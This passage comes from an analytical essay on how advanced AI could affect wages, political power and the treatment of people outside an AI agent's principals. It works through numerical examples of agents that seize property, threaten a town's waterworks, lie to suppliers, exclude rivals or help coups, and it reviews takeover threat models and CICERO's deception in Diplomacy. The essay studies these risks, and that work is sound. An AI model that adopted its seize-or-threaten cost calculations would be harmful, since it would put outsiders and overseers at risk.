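So wages stay above zero but stop rising with the economy, and workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$, enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. In the long run, computers might reach $10^{54}$. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, ten billion people would together earn at most about one part in $10^{26}$ of all income. They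 might still live well, because total income would be so large, but the rest would go to the owners of computers.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, often take machines far more computation than mathematics does. If an essential physical job needs more computing power than the world can ever spare, people will keep doing it and labour will keep a share of income. But if computing power grows without limit, this only delays Restrepo's result, unless machines can never do the job.

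Other jobs may survive because it is hard to tell how well someone has done them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay will fall towards the cost of computing wherever results are easy to measure, however skilled the work is. Work that is hard to measure would pay well until somebody found a way to measure it.

### Wages on the way there

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over the harder ones over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one helps little without more of the others.

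Automation can raise wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of tasks that only people can do, but it also lowers wages by crowding displaced workers into those tasks. Investment in new machines makes workers scarce again, which raises wages. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, some people end up doing work that machines could do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of how automation and investment interact.

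| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI within 20 years | Every task | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI within 5 years | Every task | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

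With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output at the start to about 0.5 after the collapse. Workers lose nearly two thirds of their pay, even though the economy doubles about every four years after full automation.

The outlook is worse if production depends on a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals. When such a resource earns 10% of all income in Korinek and Suh's model, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and people lose their scarcity value after 25. Some tasks always remain that only people can do, but automation still outpaces investment, which the fixed resource holds back.

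Korinek's earlier paper with Joseph Stiglitz, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), describes how wages can fall when machines that replace workers get cheaper, while the owners of other things that production needs, such as land, receive a windfall. A government could in principle tax this windfall to compensate the workers, since taxing land does not reduce its supply.

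Korinek and Suh also find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Slowing automation can help workers too, but with increasing losses of output. If AI speeds up research as well as production, the returns to everything, including labour, rise.

### Why the models disagree

Restrepo finds that AGI raises total wages, while Korinek and Suh find that it makes them collapse. Much of the disagreement comes from their different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which computers do no work. Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and people earn a premium for doing the rest. In their model, the wage would be 0.5 with no automation, the same as after full automation.

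So both results could be true. AGI might leave workers no poorer than they would be in a world without machines, but still much poorer than they are now. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They add that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth, which every model of a competitive labour market rules out.

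The models also depend on how soon AI becomes cheap enough to replace people. Thompson and colleagues suspected that this could take a long time. One reason was that the best AI had scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while people averaged 62%. Later AI systems have passed the human average, so that reason no longer holds. Their argument about cost has held up better. AI may be able to do a job but still cost more than a person, and the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013.

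Evidence from labour markets is still inconclusive. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but it did find tentative signs that firms had slowed their hiring of young people.

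These studies cover AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer figures could also mislead, because wages in the 20-year scenario rise before they collapse. A few years of rising wages would therefore be about as consistent with that scenario as with business as usual. A sudden fall in wages would not prove much either, since wages eventually recover after the burst of automation.

### Machines that make more machines

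All these models assume that firms use AI to produce things that somebody wants. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether this would remain true under competition. In its model, machines use electricity, which is in fixed supply, to make consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software determines how many new machines it makes before it starts on consumer goods, and the software copies itself onto each new machine. The most efficient machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and then makes only consumer goods.

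Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.01 replacements. If buyers can see exactly what its software does, they can refuse to pay much for its offspring, so its owner gives it less electricity and the faulty design does not have to spread. If they cannot tell the machines apart, the faulty ones multiply and crowd out the rest.

Faulty machines can spread even when buyers can tell machines apart almost perfectly. Suppose buyers can estimate, to within 0.1, how many replacements a machine made, with larger errors steadily rarer than smaller ones. They then detect the faulty machine only 0.5% of the time. Even if they destroy all its offspring whenever they detect it, its descendants still multiply by about 1.005 per generation. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers' precision is perfect, some fault is small enough to spread. In the only stable outcome, machines make only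 machines and people consume nothing.

People own all the firms and electricity in this economy, but in the stable outcome the firms make no profit and the price of electricity is zero. Secure property rights do not protect them, because their property produces nothing they can use.

The proof assumes that very large measurement errors are extremely rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the same faulty machine 5% of the time, and destroying its offspring would wipe it out. The model also assumes that nobody can correct the software or write a replacement, though real owners would surely try if their factory stopped making anything they could sell. The model is therefore a weak forecast, but it identifies a danger. An AI agent that faithfully serves its owners may lose ground to one that spends slightly more on copying itself, and the owners may not notice the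 difference.

### Being needed

If half of us stopped working today, Restrepo observes, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that people whom nobody would miss are in political danger as well. Their arguments differ in detail, but both run roughly like this:

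1. States and firms look after ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI will come to do most of what they need people for, at lower cost.
3. Competition will push states and firms to switch to AI, even if they would rather not.
4. After the switch, they will have much less reason to look after people.
5. People will not be able to make up for this with votes, savings or protests.

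All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its principals wanted. Those principals could still stop needing everyone else.

Much historical evidence supports the claim that being needed has helped people. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed within two generations. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do to the population they come from. Drago and Laine point out that Silicon Valley companies do their employees' laundry because programmers could otherwise go to a competitor.

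Technology has previously changed who is needed. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze let a small elite of charioteers dominate the battlefield, until iron made it possible to arm whole populations and power spread out again. But being needed is not enough to give people power. Slave owners needed their slaves, so they stopped them from leaving. Workers have gained most when they were needed and could also refuse to work.

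The claim about competition seems plausible for firms. A company that insists on human decisions may be too slow to survive against one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for a person but not for an AI system. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers even less choice. For states, the main pressure is military and economic rivalry.

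Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for resources or firms stop producing what they need. Consumers now account for around 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive around 60% of its income. If both figures fell sharply, most firms would no longer have a financial reason to consider ordinary people's needs.

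### Living on oil

The closest existing parallel is a *rentier state*, which lives on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its people. Many countries with rich resources have ended up poorer and worse governed than others, a pattern economists and political scientists call the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger version of this effect, because a state with AI would not even need people to run the oil wells, the army or the ministries.

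The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet in 2024 about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Norway also has enormous resources, but its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

According to Drago and Laine, the Norwegian state gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Congolese state gets about a third of its revenue from mining. The two countries have turned out very differently, so the share of revenue from resources does not determine how people fare. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil. They also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

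This suggests that today's democracies have a better chance than the comparison with oil states first implies. But Norway is an imperfect guide, because its people still do most of the country's work and pay most of its taxes, and there has not yet been a democracy whose citizens did neither.

Autocracies have also varied in how much resource money they share with their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler throughout that period. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to rulers' fear of revolt, which gives them a reason to share the money.

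Drago and Laine are not reassured by this, because a ruler who shares out of fear can stop once the danger has passed. AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might end that danger permanently. This seems right as long as the drones obey only the ruler. In that case, even his allies would have little reason to feel safe, since he would no longer need most of them either.

### Objections and replies

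Some jobs may survive because customers insist on a human. Most parents, for example, would rather have a person teach their children. Drago and Laine reply that parents will still want teachers, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools. This assumes that parents have become poor and that voters have lost control of public spending, which their argument was supposed to show.

Another hope is that AI will make society so rich that supporting everyone costs almost nothing. If American output grew tenfold, a 6% tax on it would replace all the wages American workers earn today. Drago and Laine worry that any state that taxed AI to pay for a basic income would fall behind its rivals, but a 6% tax seems unlikely to ruin a country, except perhaps one at war. They argue more convincingly that people with no power should worry about how long even a comfortable arrangement will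 last.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that the economy, the state and culture keep one another in check. If firms stop serving people, the state can regulate them, and if the state stops, voters can replace the government. They answer that influence between these institutions can just as easily do harm, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Using one institution to repair another can also weaken it. If the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, citizens no longer fund the state but depend on it for their income, which gives the government power over them.

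Most pensioners do not work or fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet they are among the groups that democratic governments treat best. They vote in large numbers, and younger people support their pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. People without jobs could have the same protection for as long as elections decide who governs. But pensioners live in a country that still runs on the work of their children and grandchildren, who could bring it to a halt by striking if a government stopped paying pensions or holding elections, and who would lose that power if AI did all the work.

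## When taking, threatening or deceiving pays better than trading

People who can no longer go on strike may still own land, savings or a business that somebody else's AI agent could use. The agent can trade for these things or take them, and if it is indifferent to the owners, it does whichever brings its principals more.

Suppose that trading with a group of outsiders is worth 30 to the agent's principals. Seizing what the outsiders own would be worth 100, but would cost 80 in equipment, legal trouble and damage. Seizure nets only 20, so the agent trades. Then a new capability, such as better hacking, cuts the cost to 40. Seizure now nets 60, and the agent takes what it used to buy. In general, it seizes when

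$$S - C > T$$

where $S$ is the value of what it can seize, $C$ is the cost of seizing it and $T$ is the value of trading. In this example the agent switches once the cost drops below 70. Years of honest dealing while the cost was 80 tell the outsiders almost nothing about what the agent will do when it is 69.

Attempts at seizure can also fail. Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, suggests looking at an AI's chance of success, how bad failure would be for it, how good its best harmless alternative is, and whether it has inhibitions about what it would have to do along the way. Suppose a failed seizure would cost the principals a further 200 in fines and lost customers. With the cost of trying at 40 and a 90% chance of success, the attempt is worth

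$$0.9 \times 100 - 40 - 0.1 \times 200 = 30$$

which is exactly what trade is worth. If the chance of success is any lower, the agent trades. Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments about AI takeover assume an AI so capable that it would almost certainly succeed, by any of a wide variety of methods. Without that assumption, the risk of failure matters a great deal. So do inhibitions, since a trained reluctance to lie is a better safeguard when every workable plan involves lying.

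### The case for compromise

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms, so that those with goals of their own can pursue them openly and have less reason to deceive us. The proposal reflects Barnett's broader view, which he has defended in many forum discussions, that compromising and getting rich lawfully usually work better than force, even for agents that care nothing about anyone else.

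He gives several reasons. War destroys much of what both sides want. A plot may fail, and each ally the plotters recruit makes a leak more likely. A very capable AI could earn a fortune instead, and he notes that Jeff Bezos has no need to steal from a minimum-wage worker. AIs would also have a stake in property law, because each will become obsolete one day. An AI that helped strip humans of their savings would set a precedent for newer AIs to do the same to it. People already live among others who do not share their values, yet hardly anyone tries to seize power over everyone else.

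Most of this also applies to a narrowly aligned agent. Its principals already have property, bank accounts and contracts that courts will enforce, so they have plenty to lose. The point about obsolescence applies less well, because the company that owns a purchasing agent will replace it with a better one but does not expect to be replaced itself.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related case with game theory. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs whose goals conflict with ours and which have no legal rights, so that their owners may shut them down at will. Each side can either attack the other or ignore it, with payoffs like these (the AIs' payoff comes first):

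| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. They could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The attacks would also be all-out. An AI that killed only the chief executive trying to shut it down could expect reprisals from many other people, so it would have reason to disable all of them first.

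Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Each trade would then make both sides a little richer, and many years of trade could be worth more than a victory. Peace becomes a stable outcome, but mutual attack remains one too, because neither side wants to be trading when the other attacks. They add that AIs that faithfully served two hostile groups of people would also be in conflict.

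Benson-Tilsen and Soares had answered an earlier version of the argument, in which Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall claimed that trade and cooperation are useful for so many goals that intelligent machines would tend to behave ethically. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only while trading gets it more than taking would. They think it reasonable to expect trade only if the machine is not much more powerful than the whole human race. An agent that could cover the land with robotic laboratories, and that nobody could stop, would have no reason to negotiate for the land.

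Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain such an agent, but they think the agent would have to be extraordinarily powerful. It would need cheap weapons that killed people, left everything else intact, and worked too fast for the losers to destroy their own crops and factories out of spite. A weaker AI might still attack people if it was short of something they need to live, such as energy.

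So the two camps largely agree about the inequality and disagree about how soon $C$ will fall. But they are mostly talking about a contest with all of humanity, and an agent that wants one town's land only has to be stronger than whoever would defend the town.

### What a compromise is worth

A peaceful bargain can also be a very bad one. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives them more than that, such as an even split.

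Now suppose AI gives one side a 90% chance of winning. That side can expect 72% from a war and the other side 8%. Both still prefer a deal, but it will leave the weaker side with between 8% and 28%. So even if Barnett is right that hardly anyone will use force, outsiders could still lose most of what they have.

Deals sometimes fail, too. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines three causes of war that he expects to be especially strong between humans and AIs. One is disagreement about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. Suppose one side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, the other thinks it has a 60% chance, and war would destroy a fifth of everything they could divide. The first side then expects to get 56% of the original total by fighting, and the second expects 48%. No peaceful split can give both sides that much, because the two shares add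 up to 104%.

Expected shifts in power can also lead to fighting. Suppose two sides are equally likely to win a fight today, but everyone expects the side with better AI to have a 90% chance in two years. The other side can expect 40% of what is at stake if it fights now, but at most 28% if it waits. The side with better AI could promise to keep giving it 40%, but nobody could enforce that promise later. The other side therefore has a reason to attack now, and the side with better AI has a reason to strike first.

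Goldstein's remaining cause of conflict is a lack of obvious limits that both sides could agree on in a war. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities, for example, but AIs may not have any. This matters less when the agents on both sides work for people, because people have cities to protect.

### How large an advantage does it take?

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force can conquer a large region with only a moderate advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and conquered the Aztec capital within about two years. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and ruled through him as a hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand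 men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannons. Kokotajlo credits their success to somewhat better technology and more experience of strategy and diplomacy.

Critics replied that smallpox was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. It may have killed more than half of the Incas, including their emperor, whose death set off a civil war. Kokotajlo answered that Pizarro would still have been hopelessly outnumbered if disease had killed 90% of his opponents, and that Afonso had no help from disease. He added that his claim might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories.

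The caveat still seems reasonable for the Americas. An army that has lost its commanders and half its soldiers is much weaker than you would guess from its headcount, and steel and horses gave the Spanish a bigger advantage than "moderate" implies. Afonso is a better example, but he took ports rather than empires, and he had excellent ships. Kokotajlo also says there were few failures, which overlooks some spectacular ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, later led about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived.

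Counting only the Spaniards is misleading. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish won by taking over one side of an existing conflict among the native peoples, not by overpowering a large population with a small force. According to Kokotajlo, they kept their bargains with these allies while they needed them and later broke the treaties. The Tlaxcalans, the most important allies, did keep some privileges for centuries.

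The East India Company is a closer parallel to a purchasing agent because it existed to trade, and by 1757 it had done so in Bengal for about a century. That year its officer Robert Clive won the battle of Plassey after secretly bribing Mir Jafar, one of the Bengali ruler's chief commanders, to hold back his troops. The bribe made it easier for the Company to seize power, and eight years later it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

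These cases suggest that how hard it is to seize something depends heavily on whether outsiders stand together. Kokotajlo proposes that an AI takeover might look more like some humans, with AI advisers, defeating other humans than like humans fighting robots. This could happen even if the advisers were perfectly loyal to the people they advised.

### Threats

An agent that makes a threat wants something from the outsider and hopes never to have to do the harm. Suppose the pool-supply company's agent wants the town to drop a planned tax on swimming pools, which would be worth 50 to the company. It threatens to disable the waterworks' control system otherwise. Carrying this out would cost the company 20, mostly in legal risk, and would cost the town 200. If there is a 60% chance that the town gives in, the threat is worth

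$$0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 20 = 22$$

so an indifferent agent makes it. An agent that gives the town's losses a weight of 0.3 counts the attack as costing 80, the company's 20 plus 0.3 of the town's 200. The threat is then worth

$$0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 80 = -2$$

and the agent does not make it. If it also counted the tax revenue the town would lose by giving in, the threat would look worse still.

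The 60% still needs explaining, because once the town has refused, disabling the waterworks costs the company 20 and gains it nothing. A town that understood this would ignore the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who make threats often need some way to commit themselves to carrying them out. An agent might need to protect its reputation with its next target, or it might hand the job to a program that it cannot stop.

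Software may be unusually good at making believable threats. Credible commitments are central to Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems. An AI that could prove what it was going to do, for example by letting others inspect its code, could make both promises and threats that others would believe.

A hostile agent does not need such devices. With a weight of −0.1 on the town's welfare, it counts the town's loss of 200 as a gain of 20, which makes the attack worthwhile, so the town has good reason to believe the threat. Principals could therefore profit from an agent that appears spiteful, even if they feel no spite themselves.

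Outsiders can protect themselves by becoming less likely to give in to threats. In this example, the threat is no longer worth making once the chance of a concession falls below about 29%, so a town known for firmly refusing might never receive one. But both sides may bind themselves at the same time, one to attack if refused and the other to refuse, and then the attack happens although neither wanted it. Clifton also discusses a defence called *surrogate goals*, in which the potential victim's agent is built to care about preventing something harmless, such as the deletion of a certain file, as much as it cares about preventing real damage. A threatener can then target the file instead, and if the threat is carried out, only the file is lost. This works only if the threatener believes that the agent really cares about the file.

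### Lies and one-sided deals

Most of the harm an agent could profitably do to a trading partner is less dramatic than a threat. Suppose it saves the company 10 by falsely telling a chlorine distributor that a competitor has quoted a lower price. If the distributor finds out, it will stop dealing with the company, and the company will lose 60 in future business. The lie is profitable if the chance of discovery is below one in six.

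An agent therefore gains most from lying when nobody can check the claim, or when the two parties will never meet again. The incentive grows if the agent can trade under a new name each time. Existing systems can already deceive their partners. Salib and Goldstein mention that CICERO, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, talked human players into alliances and then broke them. Barnett's proposal would do little to prevent this kind of lie, because the company is already free to pursue its goals openly. Its agent lies to the distributor because that is cheaper than paying the full price.

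An agent can exploit a partner without lying. Suppose an agent indicates that its company will pay a distributor 120 for the use of a storage tank, and the distributor spends 100 on one that fits only the company's lorries. Once the tank is in place, the agent offers 25, and the distributor accepts because nobody else would pay more than 20. Economists call this a *hold-up*. It is profitable when one side has sunk money into the relationship and no court will enforce the original understanding. A clear written contract would prevent it, but only if the distributor can afford to sue.

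### Keeping rivals out

If the pool-supply company is the only one in town, it makes a profit of 100. If a rival opens, price competition leaves each of them with 35. The company would lose 65 and the rival would gain only 35, so the company can outbid the rival for the one suitable warehouse in town and still be better off. The agent might buy the warehouse and leave it empty. Of the 65 in profit this protects, 35 would have gone to the rival, and the other 30 comes from customers, who would have paid lower prices if there had been two shops.

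The company makes this purchase solely to exclude its rival, so it is active harm even where competition law allows it. The purchase pays off only if it keeps rivals out. If there were ten suitable warehouses and ten firms waiting to open, the company would run out of money long before it had blocked them all.

The same reasoning applies to sabotage, though the penalty for getting caught is higher. Sabotage is most tempting when a short lead could become permanent. A company might accept risks that would make no sense in the pool supplies market if it expected that delaying a competitor by six months would let it dominate its industry for good.

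### Taking over a state

Governments set the penalties that discourage all these schemes, so controlling a government is especially valuable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without needing help from soldiers and officials, who can now refuse to give it.

In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament, but commanders of elite units refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Barnett also says that any participant might leak the plot. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is about 37%. If AI systems can do most of the work, so that the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 98%. So Barnett's argument is weakest where loyal AI can replace human accomplices.

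Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that remain when other organisations, including the armed forces, use them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Better alignment with the plotters makes their plan safer for them, because an unreliable system might betray it.

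Seizing power benefits the plotters only if they can keep it. They would have to replace or win over the people who run the power stations, the courts and the army. Salib and Goldstein observe, in a different context, that law coordinates millions of people around shared expectations. A soldier is more willing to refuse an illegal order if he expects other soldiers to refuse it too. Copies of one AI system would probably all obey such an order, unless their developers had trained them to put the law above their commander. A coup is also much riskier if several groups have AI of similar quality, because the others could detect or resist it.

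### Principals who want others to lose

In all these cases the harm was a means to something else, but some principals want the harm itself. An agent faithful to them puts a negative weight on the welfare of the people they resent, even though nothing has gone wrong in its training.

Concern about status can have this effect. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. In a laboratory experiment, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) let participants pay to destroy one another's winnings, and most of them did. Weak spite seems quite common, even though some participants in the experiment were probably reacting to unfairness, since the experimenters had given certain players extra money. But choices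 about imaginary salaries and small sums of money may not predict much about serious harm.

It also undermines the usual case for compromise. In the earlier example, an even split gave each side 50%, and a war gave each side an expected 40%. Two principals who care only about their lead over the other have no reason to prefer the split, because their expected lead is zero in both cases.

Pay can create such rivalry even between people who feel none. If a manager's bonus depends on outperforming a competitor, the competitor's loss is worth as much to the manager as an equal gain for the company. An agent that serves the manager faithfully might therefore spend company money on making the competitor do worse, which an agent serving the shareholders would do only if they gained from it too.

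Revenge targets particular people and may end when they have suffered enough. Somebody who wants to dominate others needs them to stay and obey. An agent serving such a person might stop people from leaving even if their work was worth nothing and someone offered to pay for their release.

Most spiteful people hold back because harming others is expensive. Suppose a man puts a weight of −0.1 on his former business partner's gains and losses, and could cause the partner a loss of 300 by filing repeated lawsuits. The satisfaction is worth 30 to him. If a lawyer charges 50, he doesn't sue, but if an AI agent can do it for 5, he does. A human lawyer might also have refused or talked him out of it. An agent that simply carried out his instructions would file the first suit that night, while one that served his considered interests might at least wait until morning, since people often regret what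 they ordered in anger.

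## How much concern for outsiders is enough

Few people are spiteful enough to want a stranger's waterworks to fail, and probably few would feel nothing if it did. Most people care a little about strangers, and a faithful agent reflects that concern. Some of the concern is lost when the agent works for a company. The owners of the pool-supply company may all be generous at home, but their purchasing agent takes its instructions from the company. Even an agent that gives outsiders a small positive weight may not care enough to protect them, since a weight of 0.1 failed to protect the town in the earlier example.

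### Concern that changes nothing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their result about indifferent agents to agents that care somewhat about a region. Let $\Delta u$ be the most that the region could matter to the agent, meaning the score it gives the region's best possible state minus the score it gives the worst. As before, $u$ is the best the agent can do everywhere else if it takes nothing from the region. Their Theorem 3 keeps the conditions of Theorem 2 and adds one. If the region's resources would let the agent score more than

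$$u + \Delta u$$

elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes something from the region. The proof is short. At worst, taking the resources turns the region from its best state into its worst, which costs the agent $\Delta u$, and it gains more than that elsewhere.

Suppose the difference between the best and the worst that could happen to the town is worth $2 million to its residents. For an agent that gives them a weight of 0.1, $\Delta u$ is $200,000, and the agent will interfere whenever it can gain more than that. This protection is limited because the town has only so much to lose, but the agent's gains have no such limit, so an agent that keeps finding better uses for the town's resources may eventually find one worth more than $200,000. The town isn't necessarily safe below that figure either, since the agent bought the chlorine for a gain of only $100,000.

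In the earlier Bit Universe case, the agent has four 0s at home and four bits to burn in region *h*. Suppose the bits in *h* are all 1s, and the agent now values them at 0.01 each. If it leaves *h* alone, it scores 2 at home and 0.04 in *h*. If it burns everything in *h*, it scores 4, so it burns everything. It would do the same if it valued each bit at 0.49. It leaves the region alone only if it values each bit above one half, so increasing its concern within the range from zero to one half makes no difference to what happens there.

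### The shape of the preference

The Bit Universe has this cliff because each additional 1 is worth the same to the agent however many it already has. Preferences like this are *linear*. Imagine a principal who controls a whole economy and divides it between himself, who gets $x$, and a group of outsiders with nothing of their own, who get $y$. He gives the group a weight of 0.01. If his preferences are linear, his agent maximises

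$$V = x + 0.01y$$

Every unit he gives away costs him 1 and is worth 0.01 to him, so he gives nothing, however rich he becomes.

With *logarithmic* preferences, each doubling is worth the same, so an extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot:

$$V = \ln x + 0.01 \ln y$$

Another unit for himself is now worth $1/x$, and another unit for the outsiders is worth $0.01/y$. He gives until the two are equal, at $y = 0.01x$, which leaves the outsiders with about 1% of the economy. If the economy then grows a thousandfold, their 1% is about ten times the size of the original economy.

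Other shapes give very different results with the same weight of 0.01. Here the original economy has a size of 1.

| Value he puts on his own share | Value he puts on theirs | Outsiders get at first | Outsiders get after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Square root | Square root | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.01 |
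| Logarithmic | Linear | 0 | 900 |

In the fourth row, the principal always wants more for himself, while his concern for the outsiders weakens as they get more. He gives them a fixed amount, however much the economy grows. In the last row, he eventually has enough and gives away nine tenths of everything. But he gives nothing until the economy has grown a hundredfold, and people with nothing of their own would die before then.

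Choosing a logarithm also builds in part of the answer. Since $\ln y$ falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero, this principal would find it infinitely bad for the outsiders to have nothing. Starving people may feel that way about their own situation, but it is much less plausible that most people feel that way about strangers.

Nobody knows what shape real principals' preferences will have. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) argues that linear preferences are plausible for the very rich, who will quickly satisfy their other wants and spend the rest on whatever they can never have enough of. People with linear preferences may also end up owning most of the resources, because they are more willing to gamble for large gains. But Forethought also observes that people today mostly give away a fixed fraction of what they have, however much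 good each dollar would do, which is how the logarithmic principal behaves.

### The argument from cheap generosity

Many people who expect AI to create enormous wealth think a little concern for outsiders will be enough, because anyone who wasn't cruel would give up the tiny share of output needed to support everyone. An income of $30,000 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about $250 trillion a year, which is roughly twice what the world now produces but only about 0.2% of the output of an economy a thousand times larger.

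In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom imagine a future population of digital minds that can turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to the digital minds, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Measured by total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even 0.01% of such an economy would be a great deal. Since each side gives up so little, the compromise is attractive even to people who are unsure which side has the better moral claim.

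*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a more cheerful version for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they will soon belong to a permanent underclass. Alexander thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything. Even if they did, he writes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

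Christiano has argued that even an AI with goals of its own might be this generous. He says that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want and would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to it. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers reward them for being considerate, so he sees no good reason to be confident that they would care a million times less. Evolution or training would be unlikely to remove such a small amount of kindness, since it takes almost no resources. The argument is easier to make for a narrowly aligned agent, whose concern for outsiders comes from its human principals.

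### Whether cheapness is enough

The best-known reply is Yudkowsky's, which compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He later explained that he meant wealth alone doesn't make anyone give, not that Arnault is ungenerous. An AI that did care about people would not need a whole solar system to look after them. Human bodies use roughly 100 watts each, so all of humanity uses about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

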